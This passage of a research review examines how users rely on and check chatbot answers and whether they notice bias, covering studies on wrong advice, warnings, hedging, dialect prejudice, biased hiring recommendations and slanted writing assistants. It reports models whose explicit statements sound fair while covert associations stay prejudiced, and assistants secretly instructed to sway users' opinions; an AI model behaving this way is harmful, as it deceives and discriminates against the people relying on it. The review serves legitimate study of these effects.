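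Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, also found that users' characteristics mattered most. American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change and then rated the credibility of its answers. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed the subject, were already familiar with ChatGPT or were younger gave higher ratings. Users also rated answers with a more positive tone and richer content as more credible, but Wang did not assign these features at random, so the users' own questions may have influenced both the answers and the ratings.

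Experience with chatbots had no consistent effect across these studies. More experienced users gave higher credibility ratings in Wang's study and were harder to persuade in Costello's. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found no relationship between how often people used language models and how credible they found the ChatGPT conversations. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. It is often sensible to believe ChatGPT about the climate, but not to be persuaded by a model instructed to promote a conspiracy theory.

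In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people's checking habits also depended much more on the person than on the chatbot. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked. The strongest predictor of agreement with wrong answers was how difficult people thought the question was for the chatbot, with higher ratings predicting less agreement. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing would have about a 13% chance if they rated the difficulty one standard deviation higher.

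That comparison puts style at a disadvantage, because people rated the difficulty after choosing their answer. Someone who had just rejected the chatbot's answer had a reason to say the question was too hard for it. The researchers assigned warmth at random, so they can be more confident that it caused the difference in agreement.

Small effects of style can also matter because a developer can change a chatbot's manner for all its users at once. Yazan and colleagues estimated that switching from the neutral to the warm chatbot increased users' agreement with wrong answers about as much as being one standard deviation more trusting of chatbots did.

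## How often users check answers and what makes them check more

A chatbot's manner matters less if users check its answers before acting on them. Chat logs from ordinary use give some idea of how often users check, although the logs don't record anything a user looks up elsewhere.

### Polished work in ordinary use

Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. An automated tool noted which of 11 behaviours each conversation contained, such as clarifying a goal or questioning Claude's reasoning. Anthropic treats these behaviours as signs of "AI fluency", meaning a user's skill in working with AI, not the smoothness of the AI's prose.

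In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave Claude more direction than other users, but they questioned the result less.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
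| Refining the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may see polished work as finished and feel no need to question it. They may ask for artifacts mainly when precision matters less, as in designing a screen layout rather than writing a legal analysis. Or they may check the work outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Polish is the cause only in the first explanation, and if the third is right, users may not be checking less at all.

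The study is correlational, so it can't separate these explanations. Users chose what to ask for, and someone who wants a working app differs in many ways from someone who wants advice. A fairer test would randomly assign users to see the same content as either a polished document or rough notes.

Shorter conversations are unlikely to explain why users checked less when Claude produced an artifact. Users who refined Claude's work over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't, no doubt partly because a longer conversation has more room for questions. Users refined more often when Claude produced an artifact, and that alone should have made questioning more common.

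### Failures that leave no trace

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used a similar measure of users' skill to study what happens when a chatbot fails. They sampled about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection covering May 2023 to July 2025. They then removed two large groups of near-identical requests, which left 20,969 conversations for their main analysis. They used language models to rate the user's skill in each conversation and check for signs of failure.

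A failure is visible when the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the chatbot, and invisible when the conversation seems to end well but the user didn't get what they needed. In one kind of invisible failure, the "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. In another, the "silent mismatch", it competently answers a question the user didn't ask. Potts and Sudhof call conversations with both visible and invisible failures "mixed".

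| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those with only invisible failures | 86% | 22% |
| Share of those with only visible failures | 12% | 59% |
| Average difficulty of the task (1–5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. After adjusting for task difficulty and conversation length, Potts and Sudhof found that more skilled users succeeded more often and that their failures were more likely to be visible.

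The drop from 86% to 22% makes skilled users look better protected than they are, because it doesn't account for how often they run into failures. Out of 100 conversations, the least skilled users had about 21 with only invisible failures, and the most skilled had about 14. When conversations with both visible and invisible failures are included, the figures are about 21 and 26. Skilled users reacted to a much larger share of failures, but because their tasks were harder, there were still many they didn't mention.

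The link between skill and visible failure is also partly built into the method. The models counted pushing back as a sign of skill, and pushing back makes a failure visible. Nobody asked the users what they had noticed, so if someone spotted an error and left without mentioning it, the failure would count as invisible.

### Following wrong advice

Chat logs can't show what users would have done without the chatbot. For that, researchers need a comparison group with no access to one.

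In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the intuitive wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

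The three experiments and a small additional sample included 1,372 people. When they opened the chat and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

The 73.2% figure leaves out people who never opened the chat. In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot opened it on 52.8% of the problems where it was set to give wrong answers, and then followed its advice 79.8% of the time. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such problems.

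Following wrong advice also doesn't prove that someone surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one, which some people would have given without help. The effect on accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the advice did no harm to people who left the chat closed, it must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points among those who opened it.

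Time pressure doesn't seem to be the main reason people followed wrong advice. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per problem followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with no limit. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

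People can solve a reasoning problem by thinking harder, but they can't work out a fact they never knew. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people respond to a chatbot's wrong answer when they could instead say they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in "Asterix and Obelix".

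The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. People could query the model live in the first experiment, but in the others they saw one of three answers it had given earlier. For the pirate ship, the model had answered a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, but the researchers accepted answers such as a sea monster or a griffin. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

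| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2: unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
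| 4: advice shown automatically, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

"I don't know" answers nearly disappeared every time, with the largest fall, from 44% to 3%, in experiment 1b. Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In experiment 2, unpaid participants' average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

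Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. The unpaid groups lost nothing by answering wrongly, so passing on a plausible suggestion was reasonable. Even in the paid groups, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought the suggestion was more than 50% likely to be right.

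In the unpaid groups of experiment 3, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers from about 41% to 88%. Of that 47-point rise, 30 points came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", and the other 17, which are more worrying, came from people who would otherwise have been correct.

Most participants seem to have copied the answers they saw. Of the 18 recorded answers, one was acceptable (a green turtle) and another was partly right (a white football shirt, but with the wrong trim). Someone who copied all 18 would score between 6% and 11%, depending on how the researchers marked the shirt. The unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4 scored between 7% and 11%.

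The researchers deliberately used questions that overstate how often a chatbot misleads people. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right. The only question all three got wrong was the hardest, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

Neither paper shows that fluency caused people to follow wrong advice. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident answers discourage scrutiny, but they varied whether the chatbot was right, not how well it wrote. Marcoccia and colleagues compared having an AI answer with having none. They acknowledge that people might have trusted the AI, felt that an available answer made it easier to commit to one, or stopped feeling doubt because the answer was fluent. Showing some people a clumsy answer such as "Boar is animal on front of ship" instead of a polished one would help separate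 these explanations.

### Payment and feedback

Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more careful in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. In experiment 3, it reduced the average number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. People with access to AI got about six or seven percentage points more answers right when paid for accuracy, but still did much worse than people without access. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether payment made people better at spotting bad advice or just more suspicious of all advice.

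Shaw and Nave's third experiment allows a signal detection analysis because their chatbot gave many right answers as well as wrong ones. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had solved it. The table counts rejecting the chatbot's advice as flagging an error, and applies the signal detection formulas to the average rates.

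| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected right advice | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Criterion, c | 1.00 | 0.81 |

People who received payment and feedback were much better at telling wrong advice from right, rejecting more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

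The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from feedback. Feedback alone may not be enough, since many students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues kept following an assistant after seeing that it had been wrong every time. Feedback is also rare outside the laboratory.

The remedy also works only if people can find the right answer when they try. They could do so on the reasoning problems, but mostly couldn't on the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment among people without AI in three experiments, and it raised the share of correct answers in only one.

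### Warnings

Warning users costs much less than paying them or marking their answers. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning on 419 people, who each read 18 answers by GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were genuine, a third contained a minor hallucination and a third a major one. When asked the colour of the sun seen from space, for example, the model answered white in the genuine version, pale violet in the minor hallucination and neon green in the major one.

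Half of the participants saw each answer with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Everyone rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in false answers but not in true ones, even though ratings of the true answers had plenty of room to fall. This suggests that it did more than make people suspicious of every answer. Perhaps it prompted them to compare the answers with what they already knew.

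However, the effect was small. The researchers reported that with the warning, people detected 32% of minor hallucinations, up from 25%, and 57% of major ones, up from 48%. The warning did not make them less likely to like or share false answers.

The experiment's conditions probably made warnings more effective than they would be in ordinary use. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was usually justified, and asking people to rate accuracy would have made them alert anyway. The major hallucinations were also written in an alarming style, with phrases such as "closely guarded secret", which gave readers a clue besides the facts. With a chatbot that is usually right, the same warning would appear mostly on correct answers, and users might soon stop reading it. The small warning icon that Liao and Sundar tested did not reduce trust, even though every answer in their experiment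 was false.

### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot can express doubt only about answers that are likely to be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine that expressed uncertainty in different ways. The hedges reduced overreliance on wrong answers and helped people get more questions right, especially when the system hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"). First-person hedges also made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it in general.

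A hedge could therefore discourage people from relying on right answers as well as wrong ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
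| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People treated "I'm not sure" almost as a reason to ignore the answer. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 judgements. Small differences between phrases may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 68% is far too large for that.

Because these effects are so strong, the value of hedging depends on which answers the chatbot hedges. Suppose it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and introduces 20 of the 100 with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and the rest with "I would answer it's". The next table applies the reliance rates above to three cases. In the third, the chatbot detects its own errors fairly well, and 12 of its 20 hedges are on wrong answers.

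| | Right answers relied on, out of 80 | Wrong answers relied on, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 54 | 14 |
| 20 hedges placed at random | 44 | 11 |
| 20 hedges, 12 of them on wrong answers | 49 | 6 |

Random hedges reduce reliance on right and wrong answers by the same proportion, about a fifth. Well-placed hedges prevent more than half of the errors, but still lead the user to stop relying on five right answers. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested could have placed hedges fairly well, since their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than users' judgement did, though the hedges would still have cast doubt on some correct answers.

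### Sources and contradictions

Sources and contradictions give users something specific to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports interviews in which people thought aloud while using a model, then an experiment on the features that seemed to influence them. Clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Payment with feedback had similar benefits in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but the warning tested by Nahar and colleagues did not change belief in true answers.

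Explanations increased users' reliance on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. But explanations that contradicted themselves reduced overreliance. This fits the results of Park and colleagues, whose participants noticed contradictions much more often than missing steps.

Sources can mislead users when they only appear to support an answer, like the ones Gemini cited for an invented summit. A user who saw those links without opening them could easily have become more confident in the answer. Many people also don't check answers even when checking is easy, as with the optional verification button in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

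A model that writes better contradicts itself less often. If its accuracy doesn't improve as much as its consistency, users lose one of the few signs of error that they can spot without outside knowledge. A developer could partly make up for this by showing several answers to the same question. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, each person who asked about the pirate ship saw one of three answers (a boar, a crocodile or a wolf). Anyone who had seen all three would have known that at least two were wrong. Showing several answers wouldn't expose an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception it learned from its training data.

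## Whether users notice bias in fluent answers

Contradictions between a chatbot's answers can help users spot a factual error, but they help less with bias, because a chatbot can describe each person consistently and still treat two groups differently.

### Two polite assessments

Suppose Claire and Martin both apply to lead a warehouse team. Their records are identical, and a manager asks a chatbot to assess each.

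| Applicant | Made-up assessment |
|---|---|
| Claire | "Claire brings six years of solid experience and excellent organisation. She would be a real support to a busy team, and I'd keep her in mind for a coordinator role." |
| Martin | "Martin brings six years of solid experience and excellent organisation. He has the grounding to lead a busy team, and I'd invite him to interview." |

Both assessments are courteous and plausible, and someone who read only Claire's would probably think it was kind. A reader would notice the problem only by comparing the two and seeing that Martin was considered qualified to lead and Claire to help, based on the same six years of experience.

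Even this comparison proves little, because a chatbot's answers vary and it might have recommended Claire on another try. Suppose a chatbot recommends interviewing 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. A manager who reads ten assessments of each will see, on average, six men and five women recommended. A fair chatbot that recommended 55% of both groups would still favour men by at least one recommendation about four times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap with an ordinary statistical test, the manager would need nearly 400 assessments of each sex, and almost 10,000 of each to detect a two-point gap.

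Users can't look up the correct assessment of a person the way they can look up whether Saturn has the shortest day. Researchers therefore test for bias by giving a model pairs of texts that differ only in a clue to the person's group and comparing its responses over thousands of pairs.

### Explicit statements and covert associations

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for covert bias using dialect, rather than names, as the clue. Covert bias is unequal treatment that appears in a model's choices or associations although its explicit statements sound fair. The researchers adapted a sociolinguistic method in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

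The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, with translations into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

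For each adjective, the method averages this quantity over the pairs:

log [p(adjective | dialect version) / p(adjective | standard version)]

A score of zero means the model links the adjective equally with both versions. If "lazy" has a 2% probability after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, that pair scores log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers got similar results with unpaired tweets, which are more realistic because people who use different dialects often discuss different topics.

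When researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". These associations also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials. When the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, but the experiment shows that the difference in wording alone could change a model's verdict.

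Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Average favourability | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for African Americans, when asked directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |
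| Gap | 0.93 | 2.08 |

The gap more than doubled because the explicit statements improved while the covert associations barely changed. A user who tested GPT-3.5 by asking it about African Americans would have found its answers more reassuring than GPT-3's, although both models showed about the same prejudice against the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback teaches models to mask racism. A simpler description is that the training changed the outputs that people could see and object to. Raters can mark down an insulting sentence about African Americans, but they can't see that a model gives "intelligent" a slightly lower probability after a tweet in African American English. The comparison also involves only two models, which may have differed in ways other than this training.

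### Tests of newer models

The newest model in that study was a 2023 version of GPT-4. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from the GPT-4 series on the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

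All three models generally gave the standard versions higher ratings for good traits and lower ones for bad traits. When they rated tweets one at a time, many of the differences were small, but ratings of how articulate the tweets were differed by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. The differences mostly grew when the models rated both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

People need to compare cases to see unequal treatment, but asking a model to compare them may make its treatment more unequal. An employer who asks a model for a ranked shortlist is asking for that kind of comparison.

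Labelling the dialects often made the bias worse in side-by-side ratings. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier work, but the two results are compatible. Hofmann's team asked directly about African Americans, without showing the models any dialect, whereas the later study added labels to tweets written in dialect. A model could have learned to speak well of a group without learning to rate its members' writing fairly.

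None of these three is among the leading models of late 2026. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a hiring audit that did include 2026 models, found more improvement. It tested 14 models, with more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap by 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gender gap.

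The audit suggests that developers can remove a bias, or even overcorrect for it. But it covers a kind of discrimination that employers and researchers have long tested for, and equal treatment of names doesn't guarantee equal treatment of dialects. Gaps of two points or less are far too small for a recruiter to notice in a few dozen applications.

Instructions can reduce covert bias too. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, telling GPT-4o to be fair and impartial significantly reduced its bias on association tests. Having GPT-4o review and correct DeepSeek-V3's choices reduced bias in 75% of the categories tested, so some bias remained.

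### Following biased hiring recommendations

Employers often have a person make the final decision, partly in the hope that the person will correct a biased system. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this by having 528 participants screen résumés for 16 occupations, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected that candidate therefore had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

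The recommendations were simulated. In the moderate condition, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models favoured white candidates, or reversed them. In the severe condition, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the system favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured white candidates |
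|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

People favoured neither group when they had no recommendations. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices matched them almost exactly. People departed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and they still followed them about 90% of the time.

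Participants may have been less submissive than these figures make them look. The four good candidates were equally qualified, so participants needed some way to break the tie and could follow the recommendation without passing over a better applicant. They also had little reason to suspect the system, because two candidates picked at random from the four would have come from the same group a third of the time. Although each choice was easy to defend, a company that made thousands of them would discriminate heavily.

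Wilson and colleagues asked participants about the quality and importance of the recommendations, but not whether they noticed any racial bias. Most participants rated the quality as fair or good. Those who thought it was poor were still swayed by the recommendations. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without recommendations.

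Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés. They chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. Test scores did not help predict whose choices the system would influence.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Researchers running experiments on writing assistants asked people more directly what they had noticed. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write a post about whether social media is good for society. For two-thirds of them, GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

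Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. This slant affected what people later said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had written with the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

| | Assistant agreed with the participant | Assistant disagreed |
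|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had affected their argument | 34% | About 20% |

People were three times as likely to object when the assistant opposed their own view, but even then more than half called it balanced and reasonable. However, the question combined balance and reasonableness, so neither answer fit someone who thought the suggestions were one-sided but reasonable. The researchers also asked people about their original views only after the writing task, when the assistant had already slightly influenced their answers.

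A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested whether people were responding to the assistant or just to its arguments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, some participants wrote about standardised testing with an assistant that favoured it, while others read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote alone. Those who used the assistant moved nearly half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, more than those who read the list. Even the users who accepted none of its suggestions, about 30%, shifted towards its position.

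The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so they did not have to recall their earlier views. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, their opinions moved towards the assistant's. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

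The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. So failing to notice the bias can't fully explain its influence. Writers can't learn from a warning which arguments they would have thought of without the assistant, or how far their opinion has moved.

Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where people classified items with help from an AI that made a systematic error. In two experiments, warned participants followed the biased recommendations less and were less likely to copy the error later. In a third, the warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI's help, but it made them less likely to repeat the bias when working alone. The warnings about slanted writing assistants may have achieved so little because an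 essay on the death penalty, unlike a classification, has no right answer for a wary user to look for.

What a warning says may also matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at changing people's minds about misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. The researchers checked whether people saw it as favouring the opposing party, a more pointed reason for distrust than a notice that an assistant leans one way on fracking. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how much the warning weakened ChatGPT's influence.

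### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can be slanted just by what it leaves out. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study by Abeer Alessa and colleagues in which 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries by language models. People said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading summaries of positive reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the originals.

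The models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. One reason the researchers give is that models give more weight to the beginning of a text. If a review praises a kettle for three paragraphs and then mentions that the lid broke, a summary may include the praise but leave out the broken lid.

Participants read either a review or its summary, so they couldn't compare the two. The study shows how much a summary can influence someone who hasn't seen the source, but not how well readers detect slant. The summaries also differed from the reviews in length, content and wording, any of which could have made people keener to buy. The 60% hallucination rate in the article's headline comes from a task in which models answered questions about the reviews, so it doesn't describe the summaries participants read.

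*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people's views on four publicly debated issues moved towards the position of an AI summary in their search results. The effect was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

### When people do see bias

People can be quite good at seeing slant when asked to look for it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers by 24 language models to questions on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the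 models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

This is strong evidence against the idea that fluent text keeps people from noticing bias. It also counts against the idea that people notice only bias against their own side, because Democrats had no partisan reason to complain about answers that favored their side.

But the task made slant unusually easy to see, because people compared two answers to the same question, knew they were looking for political bias, and had nothing else to do. Jakesch's participants were busy writing and saw suggestions from only one assistant. Together, the results suggest that people notice, without prompting, arguments they disagree with, but seldom look for slant in their own favour, even though they can recognise it.

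Political loyalty may influence how much slant people see. When researchers instructed models to be neutral, users perceived less left-leaning bias, especially Republicans. Race may also affect whether people notice bias, since black and white participants have differed in how often they detected skewed training data.

Readers also seem fairly cautious about stereotypes that a text states outright. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate their agreement with statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the statements in the main questionnaires were stereotypes taken from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings". The other half were established facts, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. The median rating was 3 for the stereotypes and 4 for the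 facts.

A rating of 3 is neutral, so people doubted the stereotypes more than they rejected them. Telling participants that some statements came from AI did not significantly change their ratings of the stereotypes. Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may scrutinise AI-generated content less than human writing, but this result is at least as good evidence that participants judged the statements by their content. The study also can't show how well people detect bias in general, because the stereotypes differed from the facts in truth and wording as well as in fairness.

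Showing people the overall pattern can make a less obvious bias visible. In *GLEaN* (2026), a study of image generators, people who saw material designed to reveal bias detected a substantial amount of it. Afterwards, they were less likely to believe that AI treats groups equally, and they trusted its output less. A similar display might help a recruiter by showing how often a system had recommended men and women with comparable records, which no single assessment can reveal.

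### Whether fluency hides the bias

None of these studies varied fluency on its own. Hofmann's and Kondapally's teams tested models, not readers. Wilson's team varied which candidates the system recommended, Jakesch's varied which side the assistant took, and Westwood's compared the answers of different models. Williams-Ceci's team compared live suggestions with a static list, which changed how people encountered the arguments but not how well they were written. The product summaries probably read differently from the original reviews, but their content also differed. The experiments on people therefore show that bias in fluent text can influence readers, often without their noticing, but they don't show that fluency hides the bias.

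Fluency could hardly make some kinds of bias harder to notice, because a reader who sees only one assessment can't detect them anyway. Even if the chatbot had written Claire's assessment in broken English, a reader would have to compare it with Martin's to see the unequal treatment.

Fluency is more likely to affect whether users notice bias when the bias is visible within a single answer. "Claire is woman, so better for helping than for boss" states the stereotype, while "Claire's warm, collaborative manner would make her a natural support to the team" implies it tactfully. Many readers would object to the first and accept the second. But the second also omits the claim that Claire's sex is the reason, so readers might be reacting to its tact rather than its fluency.

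An experimenter could separate the effects of tact and fluency by writing three assessments, one bluntly biased, one tactfully biased and one fair, each in both clumsy and polished prose. To study covert bias, the experimenter could instead show readers 20 matched pairs of assessments, each pair covering a man and a woman, and ask whether the chatbot treats men and women alike. If readers of the polished pairs missed a difference that readers of the clumsy pairs noticed, that would show that fluency makes bias harder to detect.

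## Whether users notice or consider problems in training data

Many of the errors and biases in a chatbot's answers come from its training data, which users almost never see. At most, an answer mentions where a claim came from. In the chat logs that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the checkable answers that users engaged with appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small check, the software that detected these appeals was right about two-thirds of the time. After adjusting for that, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses, though the logs may be missing some links that users saw. Even a working link leads to a page about the claim rather than to the model's training data.

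Researchers have shown people samples of training data, or told them about problems with it, to see whether this changes their judgement. The most direct evidence on whether people can recognise a problem comes from research on a system that classified photographs of faces, not a chatbot.

### Happy white faces and sad black faces

Suppose a developer trains an emotion-recognition program on 100 photographs of smiling white people, labelled "happy", and 100 of frowning black people, labelled "sad". The program could classify all 200 correctly using either the mouth or skin colour. If it learned to use skin colour, it would label a smiling black woman "sad". If all 200 photographs showed white people, skin colour couldn't predict the label, but the program would have been trained on no black faces and might often misclassify them.

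*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) tested whether people notice problems in training data. In three online experiments, 769 people saw training images for a prototype meant to recognise facial expressions.

| Experiment | Training images | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happy faces mostly white, sad faces mostly black | Several racial groups, mostly white |
| 2 | Some racial groups missing, for example only white faces in both categories | Several racial groups, mostly white |
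| 3 | One of five sets: happy white and sad black, happy black and sad white, all white, all black, or no link between race and emotion | Equal numbers of black and white people |

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most participants across the three experiments noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. In the third experiment, black participants were more likely than white participants to notice bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were black. Penn State does not report the size of these differences.

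Black participants seem to have reacted more to an unflattering portrayal of their own group than to the link between race and emotion. Training images of happy black people and sad white people contain the same kind of link and could cause the same kind of error for white people.

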